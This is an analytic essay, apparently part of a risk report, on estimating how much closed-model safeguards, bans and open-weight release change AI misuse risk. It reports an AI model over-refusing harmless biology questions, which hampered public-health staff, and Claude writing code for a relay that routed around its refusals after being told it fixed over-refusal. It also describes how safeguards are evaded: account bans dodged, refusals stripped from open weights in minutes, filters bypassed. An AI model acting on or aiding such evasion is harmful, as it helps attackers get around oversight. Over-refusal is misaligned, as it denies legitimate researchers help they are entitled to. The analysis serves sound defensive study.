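Testing only the version that the developer releases can make d look like zero. With gpt-oss, the refusals hid an ability above the expert baseline, and anyone who holds the weights can try to remove the refusals. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report*, published in November 2026 with the company's first open-weight model, gives as its headline safety figure that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests. This figure describes the model before anyone alters it, so it can't be used to estimate d. The report also includes evaluations on biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyber offence, and an independent cyber evaluation by Irregular. These are the parts to use in estimating d, after checking whether the testers first removed the refusals and gave the model the tools an attacker would have.

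Weak elicitation is harder to spot, because a model that could have done better looks the same as one that couldn't. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training dataset was fairly small, their tools were simple, and an attacker might gain by restoring material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. Even so, people who used the models more were not clearly more likely to succeed at cell culture, so more practice with AI might not have changed much. A useful precaution is to ask what a more determined or better equipped user would have done, and to raise the upper end of the range for d.

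A value for d also goes out of date. Participants in the laboratory trial did not get GPT-5 until the trial's seventh week, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate for the most advanced models. The cyber results for gpt-oss are even more out of date. In August 2025 no model in OpenAI's test could complete a simulated network attack unaided, but a year later Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because the model had become so good at finding security flaws. Closed models have advanced too. James Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced states develop weapons of mass destruction.

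No one has shown how fast d rises with newer models. The forecasters expected a slow increase, with 7% of the AI group succeeding if the laboratory trial were repeated in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Parry and colleagues note that benchmark progress has outpaced most forecasters' near-term expectations, although most respondents overestimated both groups in the 2025 trial. For a model released in late 2026, the 2025 result is better used as a starting value than as an upper limit.

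Correct answers do not amount to a completed attack. Zhang and colleagues write that AI may be materially lowering the expertise barrier to biological weapons, but they leave open whether the gains they measured carry over to a laboratory. The laboratory trial does not prove that d is zero either, because its interval includes a gain of several percentage points.

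## Estimating how much misuse closed-model safeguards stop

When attackers have to go through a company, they gain only a share of the added chance d, called the leak-through share s. An attacker needs enough answers to finish a project, so refusals lower s only if they make the project fail or delay it so long that the attacker gives up. A model that refuses 90% of harmful requests therefore doesn't necessarily have an s of 10%. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse the company found between December 2025 and August 2026, describes an Iranian operator who used Claude to build spyware even though it refused nine out of ten of the operator's openly malicious requests.

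### Measuring effort instead of refusals

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out a way to estimate how much misuse safeguards stop. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Some safety cases rest on the model being too weak to do the harm, and others on safeguards preventing it, a distinction Google DeepMind also draws in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). Clymer and colleagues assume a model that could do the harm, so their argument depends on the safeguards. They use a hypothetical developer and report no results for a real model. They assume the attacker is a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks on an attempt.

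The developer asks experts to write a set of harmful requests that cover what such a person would need. It then pays a red team, people who are good at getting past safeguards, to get useful answers from the model. It grades each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. For each tester, this produces a curve relating hours spent on evasion to the number of requests fulfilled.

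The testers should be more skilled than the attackers they simulate and motivated to succeed. Clymer and colleagues suggest paying contractors a bonus for success and excluding anyone who owns shares in the company. Testers may use anything a novice could, including tricks sold on black markets.

Bans would keep interrupting this test, so the developer measures them separately. Testers keep their accounts, but the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty to their score. A second team works out the size of the penalty by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks. Experts estimate how much faster someone willing to break the law could do this.

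The test also has to account for repairs to the safeguards. The hypothetical developer retrains its filters every 24 hours on the bypasses it has discovered. A tester who finds a bypass that works on every request could get through the whole list in an afternoon, whereas a real attacker needs answers over many weeks and might lose the bypass the next day. In the test, the developer therefore also updates the filters after every three fulfilled requests, the most its experts think a novice could use in a day.

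### From delay to deterrence

To turn hours into risk, one needs to know how long attackers are willing to keep going. Let p₀(t) be the chance of success for someone who spends time t on an attempt without the model, p₁(t) the chance with unrestricted use, and p₂(t) the chance with safeguards in force. A user of the unrestricted model makes Q requests per unit of time, so r requests take r/Q. If getting those requests past the safeguards takes a further E(r), then

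p₂(r/Q + E(r)) = p₁(r/Q).

Attackers reach the same chance of success later, and some will have given up by then. To estimate the yearly risk without the model (R₀), with unrestricted use (R₁) and with safeguards (R₂), Clymer and colleagues average each curve over the time that different people would invest, then multiply by the number of attempts and the damage per success. Their printed formula for R₀ contains the curve for unrestricted use, which looks like a misprint, because their text describes R₀ as the risk with no model.

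They calculate R₂ − R₀, the risk the model adds despite its safeguards. Dividing by the risk it would add without them gives the leak-through share:

s = (R₂ − R₀) / (R₁ − R₀).

The number of attempts and the damage per success cancel out, which is convenient because both are very uncertain.

Suppose a project takes 12 months without AI, six months with an unrestricted model and ten months with a safeguarded one, and everyone who persists that long succeeds. Of 100 people who start, 20 would persist for six months, eight for ten months and five for 12 months. Unrestricted use then adds 15 successes and safeguarded use adds three, so s is 3/15, or 20%. If the attackers were more patient and 18 of them, rather than eight, would persist for ten months, s would be 87% with the same safeguards. Even a perfect test of the safeguards can't determine s, because s also depends on the attackers' persistence,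 which experts have to guess.

If getting past the safeguards took longer than the six months the model saves, the attacker would do better to ignore the model, so s would be zero. The equation alone would give a negative value, wrongly implying that access to a heavily safeguarded model leaves attackers worse off than having no model.

Clymer and colleagues concede that some of their assumptions are false. Their model assumes that AI affects an attempt only by changing how long it takes, and that attackers make the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards. They argue that a developer can choose each assumption so that it overstates the risk. That is sensible for a company deciding whether a launch is safe enough, but it yields an upper limit for s. Comparing closed models with open weights using that limit and mid-range values for everything else will overstate the risk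 from closed models.

### The value of a ban

Suppose a project needs 20 sessions with a model, and each session carries a 10% chance that the company bans the account. The chance of getting through all 20 on one account is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Anyone who assumes one account per attacker would conclude that bans stop 88% of such projects.

But a banned user keeps the answers from earlier sessions. If a session that ends in a ban yields nothing and all other progress carries over to the next account, the user will be banned 20 × 0.1 / 0.9, or about 2.2, times on average before finishing. A user willing to use up to five accounts would finish 91% of the time. If opening each new account takes a week, bans delay the average project by about two weeks, and that delay belongs in E(r) with other time spent on evasion.

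Bans would be far more effective if they erased the user's progress. The user would then need 20 sessions in a row without a ban, and on average would go through 72 sessions and lose seven accounts to get there. Few real projects lose their progress this way, because people save what they learn.

Reporting users to the authorities can matter more than closing their accounts. If one ban in four led the police to stop the project, the user's chance of finishing it would fall to 58%, no matter how many accounts they could open.

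The fixed 10% is a simplification. After banning someone, a company knows what to look for and may be able to link the new account to the old one, but the user has also learned what gets an account banned. An estimate should therefore use evidence on how quickly banned users return and how long they last before being banned again.

### Updating the estimate after launch

Safeguards can weaken after launch, because many more people look for ways past them and anyone who finds one can publish it. Clymer and colleagues want the red team to keep working for as long as the model is available. If the estimated risk is on track to exceed the developer's limit, they would give the developer one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access.

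Clymer and colleagues chose a one-month response time arbitrarily, then checked it with a simulation in which a bypass that works on every request suddenly appears. Attackers who are partway through a project speed up, and the risk climbs. With their example values, the risk took three months to cross the limit, so a developer that reacted within one month would be in time. A one-month response works only against slow projects. The researchers leave open what to do about harms that take a few days or a handful of requests, as some cyberattacks might.

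Periods when safeguards fail also raise the average s. If s is 10% for 11 months of the year and safeguards fail completely for one month, the average is 17.5%. By December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025). The time its experts needed rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. Several hours is still short compared with a project of many months, so an estimate for skilled attackers should allow for such failures. Novices would need longer, or would have to get the method from someone else.

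The safety case also assumes that no outsider is both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. This assumption fails if someone steals the weights, and the theft rate h accounts for that possibility.

### Five biology cases at Anthropic

Evidence from real users is scarce because only the companies can see it. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes five cases in which people used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. The company withheld the names of the scientists, their institutions and their countries.

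| Research | What the safeguards did | What the user still got |
|---|---|---|
| Making chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading immunity | Blocked requests for help with a grant application | Later, editing help with research papers |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Kept the work off Anthropic's stronger models | Weeks of help from two weaker models |
| How orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade immunity | Did not block it | A full grant application, drafted in about an hour |
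| A collection of venom molecules and software to optimise them | Largely did not block it | Help building both |
| Redesigning toxins by computer | Largely did not block it | Help with the research and its progress reports |

The chikungunya case began in May 2026, when an automated filter blocked the grant application. The work was planned for a military research institute, so Anthropic investigated. It found that the requests came through a relay, a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. When Claude refused a request, the relay could send it to a competitor's model instead.

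Anthropic banned the associated accounts and worked with partners to take down the relay networks. The operator returned within days and, within weeks, was developing the platform through subscriptions under new identities. The operator also changed the relay to send biology requests to more permissive models from the start. Claude wrote much of the code for this change because the operator described it as a fix for excessive refusals.

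The filter worked on Claude, where it blocked every exchange about the original application. But s for the researchers also depends on what the other models answered, which Anthropic doesn't report. The case confirms that some users switch providers when one refuses them, as the earlier formula assumed. It also suggests that the invented figure of a week per new account is not wildly off for an organised operator, although a single operator is weak evidence for any number.

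In the bird flu case, the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are older or smaller models with lighter safeguards. The models helped with study design, data analysis and writing. Anthropic judges that this help was mostly clerical and much less than a stronger model would have given. If so, the safeguards on the stronger models prevented most, but not all, of the researcher's potential gain. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's judgement against the messages.

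The other three cases show the limits of the filter, which Anthropic designed to keep novices from making known biological weapons capable of catastrophe. The orthopox application dealt mainly with weakening a virus, and the toxin researchers mostly described medical aims such as new painkillers, so the filter let nearly all of this through by design. Yet the same knowledge could help someone preserve a virus's defences or make a paralysing agent. Anthropic concludes that a filter can't allow beneficial work and prevent harmful work when the requests look the same, and that the strongest biological capabilities can be offered safely only to vetted users. Anthropic would sell that service, but its commercial interest doesn't determine whether the argument is sound.

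### Known cases and unknown ones

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity that it associated with adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for both good and harm. Counting all 35 as weapons projects, or multiplying them by 12 to get 420 attempts a year, would therefore be a serious mistake.

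Even for the five cases, Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm, but it argues that skilled actors hide their aims and that the researchers themselves may not know what their work is for. Its example is Biopreparat, the Soviet weapons programme, where most of the thousands of scientists believed they were doing basic or defensive research. That history is a good reason to watch such work. But if a weapons programme and a vaccine laboratory would both be expected to send innocent-looking requests, we can't use the requests to tell them apart.

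The bans are also weaker evidence of detection than they seem. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* opens by reporting that the company blocked the scientists, but Anthropic blocked their accounts and not most of their requests. In the two toxin cases, it banned the users for evading its regional restrictions. A scientist doing the same work in a permitted country might have kept the account.

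Nobody outside Anthropic knows how many similar users it missed, and Anthropic may not know either. Its *Threat Intelligence* report lists its sources as detection tools, the company's enforcement team, intelligence partners and public information. A user missed by all four never appears in a report, so the number of bans is weak evidence about s. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Those could be 80% of 1,040 such accounts or 20% of 4,160.

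A developer could estimate the share of misuse it catches by running test accounts that imitate misuse, without telling the enforcement team which accounts are tests. The share of these accounts that the team bans, and how long it takes, would be direct evidence for the ban calculation. Some would have to imitate patient users with plausible scientific aims, since openly malicious users are the easiest to catch.

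### Different values for different attackers

The biology cases suggest splitting s by what the filter covers. Suppose 60% of the help a model could give to a project falls under the filter, and the safeguards stop 90% of that. The 6% that gets through, plus the 40% outside the filter, gives an s of 46%. A test of covered requests alone would put s at 10%. This calculation treats all help as interchangeable. If the project can't succeed without the help that the filter covers, s is closer to 10%.

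The filter probably covers most of what novices who want a known weapon need, and these are the users Clymer and colleagues' method describes. For them, Anterola and colleagues' guess of 0.2 to 0.3 for a filtered service seems a reasonable starting point until a developer publishes a red-team curve. That guess looks far too low for trained scientists doing work like that in the last three cases. The scientists in those cases got nearly everything they asked for until the company closed their accounts, so s is close to one for such users while their accounts stay open.

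This matters for the total because such scientists already have the practical skill that the novices in the laboratory trial lacked. Most will never attempt an attack, which lowers A for the group but not s for the few who might.

### What blocking costs legitimate researchers

A developer can lower s by blocking more people, but nearly all of them will be harmless. If a million people ask a model about biology and ten of them are attackers, a filter that catches 90% of the attackers and wrongly blocks 1% of everyone else will stop nine attackers and about 10,000 harmless people.

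Anthropic went much further when it launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company deliberately blocked almost all biology questions because it thought misuse could be catastrophic and wanted to release the model for other work. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) reported that users found the model would not explain how a caterpillar becomes a butterfly. In a small unreviewed test on seconds0.pages.dev, the filter blocked 43 of 120 harmless exam questions, including all 15 on high-school biology but only 11 of the 15 on virology, so at launch it was hardly separating dangerous topics from safe ones.

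Anthropic passes many questions blocked on Fable 5 to a less capable model, so the user often gets a weaker answer instead of a refusal. Blocking can still do serious harm. Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Claude's restrictions hampered staff of the CDC, the American public health agency, during a hantavirus outbreak. It also reports that OpenAI's executives have been reluctant to refuse large numbers of biology questions because public-health workers and drug researchers rely on the answers. Slowing work on outbreaks and vaccines can also raise the risk estimate, because it makes a successful attack more harmful.

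Heavy blocking can also push people towards services that nobody monitors. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes a researcher's test of six models on a technique for preparing patient samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Four open-weight models answered, and a molecular biologist scored the best of their answers at 85%, compared with 75% for the older Claude Opus 5. The test used only one question and one judge, but it shows why a frustrated scientist might stop using a closed model. The chikungunya relay had such customers too. Its developer described academic researchers as sensitive to Claude's blocks. Harmless scientists who join a relay help to fund it and make its more worrying users harder to identify.

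Better filters and vetting can reduce these drawbacks. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* claims 60% fewer false alarms in cybersecurity than before, and announces a programme, developed with the US government, that will give scientists access to the advanced biology capabilities of Claude Mythos 5.1. Vetting should work well against novices, who have no laboratory or institution, but it will work less well against people like those in the five cases, who were working scientists at real institutions.

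Whether stricter blocking is worthwhile depends on the other terms of the estimate. Suppose it lowers s from 0.3 to 0.1, and unrestricted use would add 0.001 catastrophes a year. Stricter blocking then prevents 0.0002 catastrophes a year. If each is an epidemic of the size Righetti studied, with 2.5 million deaths, that prevents 500 expected deaths a year. Few people would object to blocking some homework questions to prevent that many deaths, although they might object to slowing the response to outbreaks. But if attackers can download an open-weight model that gives them three quarters of the same gain, the same reduction in s prevents nothing, and the stricter blocking still hinders legitimate researchers just as much.

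## Testing whether safeguards survive the release of weights

For a closed model, the leak-through share s depends on how persistent attackers are and on what the company's filters cover. For uncontrolled weights, the formula assumes that s is 1, because it counts every uncontrolled year in full. This is right only if no safeguard survives release. If some protection does survive, the uncontrolled years need a share of their own, sᵣ, and the term in brackets becomes

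s × years under control + sᵣ × years uncontrolled.

The argument for setting sᵣ at 1 is that anyone running a model can switch off its external filters, that removing its refusal training is cheap, and that people without the skill to remove it can get an altered copy from someone else. The first premise is hardly disputed, but the other two need evidence.

### The cost of removing refusals

In 2023, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish reduced the refusal rate of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to about 1%. They used one graphics card and spent less than $200. Removing safeguards has since become faster and takes much less skill. In May 2026 the Financial Times removed them from Meta's newer Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, without specialist hardware, according to its report, which The Irish Times reprinted as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google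 models in minutes*. The altered model answered questions about a poison that the original had refused to answer. The developer of the tool the newspaper used said he had altered Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found the same in a more systematic test, *TamperBench*. They tried nine kinds of alteration on 21 open-weight models, with 40 settings for each combination of model and alteration. They scored the altered models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for fuller compliance and more specific, convincing answers. To exclude models that the alteration had ruined, they counted only versions that lost no more than 10% of their score on a general knowledge test. Each of the 21 models had at least one such version that scored above 0.74.

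None of those 21 models had more than 8 billion weights, which is small by current standards. Removing safeguards is less predictable in the largest models and can damage them, although researchers have done it with Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights. Developers could test this on their own models by trying to remove the safeguards before release and publishing the results. But Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported a malicious fine-tuning test before release.

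### How altered copies reach other people

Most attackers don't need to alter a model themselves. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report, says that Hugging Face hosted about 600 models altered by one popular method in 2024 and more than 6,000 by May 2026. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, gives more than 6,500 for July. His figure covers models under several labels, so it can't be compared with the May figure to measure growth. He also reports that Hugging Face took down one model marketed for cyberattacks but left many altered models up.

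The developer of the tool in the Financial Times test claims that people have used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which have been downloaded 13 million times. That would average about 3,700 downloads per model. Even if his figures are right, they don't measure how many people use the models, since one person can download many models or the same one repeatedly.

The number of attackers is even harder to estimate because use of altered models is hard to observe. WXXI News mentions people using them to make pornography and security researchers using them to study attacks, and says police may use them to simulate terrorist plots. The developer of a tool for altering models defends their benefits by objecting to a handful of companies deciding what an AI system may answer, but doesn't dispute that altered models are easy to get.

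The first good altered copy of a capable model matters far more to an attacker than later ones. Additional copies make the model easier to find and harder to delete, but not more dangerous.

Hardware is still an obstacle to running the largest models, but novices no longer need to run them themselves. SC Media reported that in September 2026, within about a month of GLM-5.3's weights being released, a company was offering an altered version of the model through a web browser. The company said the service was for security teams that need to imitate attackers, but it had not yet introduced robust identity checks.

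A hosted service puts a company between the user and the model again, and that company could refuse requests or ban users. This company offers its customers tools for adding their own restrictions and says it is working on preventing violence. Any protection this gives is fragile, because anyone with enough computing power can set up a competing service with the same weights and no restrictions.

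### What altered models answer, and what they know

A model without its safeguards is useful to an attacker only if it complies with the request and knows the answer. Tech Against Terrorism, which works against terrorist use of the internet, tested compliance in a pilot benchmark published in July 2026. It graded nearly 2,500 responses from four closed models, 21 ordinary open-weight models and two open-weight models without their safeguards. The two without safeguards complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Across all 27 models, 57% of responses were full refusals, and about a third gave real help beyond what an ordinary search would find.

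Among the unaltered models, closed ones were not consistently safer. Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, did best, with the Chinese open-weight model MiniMax close behind. Models complied 17% of the time when the user announced a harmful purpose and 42% when the user claimed to be a researcher asking for the same thing. So even an unaltered model may offer little protection against an attacker who lies about their purpose.

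The pilot covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse that Tech Against Terrorism had identified. Each test was a single question with no second attempt, so persistent users would probably have got more out of the unaltered models. The pilot also left out monitoring and account bans, so its results for closed models can't be used as values of s.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) measured compliance and knowledge separately in open-weight models from Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families. The Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests about biology before their safeguards were removed, and with up to 95% afterwards. Their scores on multiple-choice questions about related but harmless biology ranged from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest. Removing the safeguards hardly changed these scores, because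 the safeguards had made the models refuse requests without reducing their knowledge.

To combine the two measurements, Dombrowski and colleagues multiply them:

effective dangerous capability = share of requests complied with × share of questions answered correctly.

A model that complies with 95% of requests and gets 85% of the questions right scores about 0.81. At 5% compliance, the same model scores about 0.04. This difference, called the safety gap, grew with model size because larger models know more. A developer that tests only the version with its refusals intact could therefore see almost no change between generations even as releasing the weights becomes more dangerous.

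The product is only a rough measure. With four options per question, guessing alone gives 25%, so scores of 55% and 85% correspond to knowing roughly 40% and 80% of the answers. The largest Llama model would then know twice as much as the smallest, and the raw scores understate how quickly the gap grows. However, Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that models may be worse at dangerous questions than at the harmless ones in the test, which would make the product too high.

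### Objections to setting the share at 1

Removing refusals can't add knowledge that a model lacks, but this is a reason to expect a low d rather than a low sᵣ. Setting sᵣ at 1 only means that attackers get whatever the model can provide. If that includes nothing useful to them, d is close to zero, and multiplying it by 1 leaves it there.

The objection that alteration damages the model is relevant to sᵣ. Dombrowski and colleagues found that one method of removing safeguards lowered scores on harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, although the loss was smaller in larger models. Another method made no material difference, and attackers can choose that one. If the best available altered copy gives an attacker 90% of what the undamaged model would, sᵣ is 0.9, which is a small correction compared with the uncertainty in A and d.

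The estimate needs the share of attackers who use an altered model, which could be very different from the share of all users who do. Advocates of open weights can point out that many users never alter a model, though no one seems to have measured how many. Suppose 99% of all users keep the original version while every serious attacker downloads an altered one. Then sᵣ is still 1. If 30% of the attackers in some group were careless enough to use the original, and it gave them 40% of the help an altered version would, sᵣ for that group would be 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.82. That might describe people who act on impulse, but someone who spends months preparing a biological weapon would very likely look for a version that doesn't refuse.

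If a model's only built-in protection is ordinary refusal training, sᵣ should therefore be 1 or very close to it. A substantially lower value would require protection that still works after someone alters the weights.

### Training a model to resist alteration

Researchers have tried to train models so that attempts to alter them either fail or ruin the model. They usually measure resistance by the number of retraining steps a model withstands. In each step, the model processes a batch of examples and its weights are then adjusted slightly. Casper and colleagues report that the developers of these defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but that the best result in other researchers' tests is only several hundred steps. Defences that last longer tend to make the model less fluent or less knowledgeable.

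Hossain and colleagues tested 21 models, including five with tamper-resistant defences, and all five failed against at least one attack. The researchers used the weights that the defences' developers had published, so faulty reimplementation can't explain the failures. At present, tamper-resistant training is not a good reason to lower sᵣ.

These failures probably occur because training applied late in a model's development suppresses knowledge without erasing it. A little further training then brings the knowledge back. A developer could avoid this by ensuring the model never learns the material.

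### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They used a list of biological terms to find documents possibly related to biological weapons. Their stricter filter removed every document with at least two of these terms, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in the final phase. A milder filter used a second program to check the flagged documents in the final phase and restore the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of ability outside biology.

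They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by retraining the filtered models on about 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of scientific text related to biological threats. The models still resisted this after 10,000 training steps, more than ten times what earlier defences had withstood. Retraining on unrelated text didn't bring the knowledge back either, although it quickly undid the other defences in the comparison.

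Even 10,000 steps take little computing. Each attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which would cost $136 if renting each processor cost $4 an hour. O'Brien and colleagues therefore think that getting the right text would be harder for an attacker. They used an existing research collection that, together with its tests, had cost more than $200,000 to produce. They suggest that assembling good material could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and take a lot of expert time, but they leave open how much material an attacker would need.

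An attacker may not need to retrain the model. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a summary of a scientific paper along with each question, the models answered about as well as an unfiltered one. Adding a defence that suppresses dangerous answers prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both retraining and supplied documents.

O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model adds little in such cases, because a person who can find the document can also read it. The evidence is mixed. In the novice study by Zhang and colleagues, internet access alone was clearly not enough, but AI made no clear difference on the task where everyone received the key paper. Casper and colleagues add that human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, and that the same may be true of models, in which case a filtered model would also be worse at finding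 the papers it needs. They know of no direct test in large models.

Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that a model without dangerous knowledge may know too little to detect when someone is using it for a malicious purpose, according to The Irish Times. This could matter for a model that still refuses requests, but not once someone has removed the refusals, because the model would then help even if it detected the malicious purpose.

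How well filtering works also depends on the subject and on how thoroughly the developer does it. Casper and colleagues note that a filter OpenAI applied to gpt-oss was ineffective. They conclude from the research so far that filtering can work when it removes a whole field of science or engineering, but not when it targets a narrow topic or a general tendency such as toxicity. It is unclear whether filtering can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

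*Deep Ignorance* is good evidence that filtering can durably keep knowledge of a field of biology out of a small model. It is weak evidence about the leading open-weight models because the models in the study were far less capable, could not hold a conversation and were tested on multiple-choice questions. Larger models might infer some of the missing knowledge from harmless text, and nobody knows how much more a developer would have to filter to prevent that.

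### Removing knowledge before release

Filtering deprives everyone of the knowledge, including vaccine researchers. A developer that wanted to offer it to vetted users would have to train a second model, which is very expensive. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative that the software firm AE Studio developed with Anthropic. During training, most of what the model learns from hazardous text on each subject goes into a separate part of the network, called a module. The developer can later delete a module without changing the rest of the model. It could, for example, publish the weights without the virology module and keep the complete model on its own servers for approved laboratories.

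In a model with 800 million weights, the researchers made modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised computer code. Deleting a module removed the knowledge nearly as well as filtering that subject out of the training data, and the model resisted retraining about as well as a filtered one. A method for removing knowledge after training did much worse, since retraining restored almost all of what it had removed. Deleting a module also removed more knowledge than filtering did when half of the training text had no label showing its subject.

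The researchers repeated the virology test on models with between 50 million and 5 billion weights. Compared with ordinary models of the same size, the larger models lost more virology knowledge than the smaller ones did and recovered less of it through retraining. This is encouraging, but the larger models still had more virology knowledge than the smaller ones after deletion, so a very large model could retain enough to be dangerous. Any useful assistant also has to follow instructions, and Roland and colleagues list how to teach this to a model built this way as an open problem. Anthropic calls the results preliminary, has not used the method in its production models and is unsure whether it ever will. The method is a reason to expect that sᵣ could fall in future, but it does not justify lowering sᵣ for any existing model.

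### When a lower value is justified

How long a built-in defence lasts can matter more than how strong it is at first, because the protection lasts only until someone breaks it and publishes the result. Suppose a defence holds sᵣ at 0.3 until a restored copy appears, and the weights are uncontrolled for four years. If someone publishes a restored copy after three months, sᵣ averages (0.25 × 0.3 + 3.75 × 1) / 4, or about 0.96, over the four years. If it takes two years, the average is 0.65.

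For this reason, filtering might last much longer than refusal training. Many people want a model that never refuses, so hobbyists remove refusals within hours and share the results. Far fewer people want to restore detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses, and doing so takes expertise and hazardous text. A state laboratory could probably do it but would have reasons not to publish the result. A filtered model could keep sᵣ low for novices for years while giving almost no protection against states.

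To justify a low value for a particular release, a developer would need tests on the actual model at full size, preferably run by outsiders. The testers should have a budget like that of the attackers in question and be free to combine retraining with supplied documents. They should also measure performance on realistic tasks as well as multiple-choice questions. Even perfect filtering prevents little misuse if attackers can download an equally capable unfiltered model.

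Such tests could inform either d or sᵣ, and an analyst could easily count the same protection in both. Suppose an unfiltered model would add 2 percentage points to an attacker's chance of success, and the filtered version, without refusals and with documents supplied, adds 1.2. The analyst can keep d at 2 points and set sᵣ to 0.6, or set d to 1.2 points for the released model and leave sᵣ at 1. Both give 1.2 points. Using both lower values would give 0.72 points, which counts the filter's protection twice.

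## Estimating how long a capability stays behind access controls

Refusals are so easy to remove from a model with public weights that keeping a model closed protects people mainly until someone releases an equally capable one. The release lag, L, is the time between a closed model first reaching a given level of performance and an open-weight model first matching it. For past capabilities, L can be calculated from those two dates, but most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as the same level of performance.

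### Matching scores on a general index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measures how far open-weight models lag behind the leading model using its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the leading model at the time was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months. An earlier analysis found a gap of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

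The result depends heavily on the word "significantly". Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in April 2026, scored 151.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. Under the 5% rule, a model that close behind may count as having caught up. When Epoch AI required the open model's own score to be higher, the average gap grew from four months to six. Four months is the more cautious figure for someone worried about misuse, but six is probably closer to what people usually mean by catching up.

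Epoch AI gives two reasons why even this may be too short. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones, and leading companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight. It also notes that private benchmarks may overstate the gap, because the people who have them often test open models through outside hosting companies, whose versions may perform worse than the original.

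### Matching performance on hacking tasks

An estimate of catastrophic misuse needs the lag for dangerous capabilities, which a general index can hide. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a figure for the lag in hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It covers Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which AISI chose as candidates for the open-weight model most capable at hacking when each was released. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, also judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable at its release.

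AISI gave the models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from ones a technically minded beginner could solve to ones that require ten years of experience. It also let the models attack simulated networks without human help. One of these, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete all 32 steps of the attack.

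The lag for GLM-5.2 depends on the test. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) matched it to closed models on a general index run by the company Artificial Analysis, which gives a third figure in addition to AISI's two.

| Test | Closed model that GLM-5.2 roughly matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
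| Simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, suggests that open models can look strong on the surface but generalise less well than closed ones, which would explain the longer lag on the networks. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models. AISI more cautiously treats the seven-month lag as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan.

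In AISI's unpublished tests of open models from January to September 2025, the lag was six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3, in an analysis from October 2026. The two organisations used different tests, so these figures don't show whether the gap is closing or widening. For hacking, six months is a reasonable central value for L.

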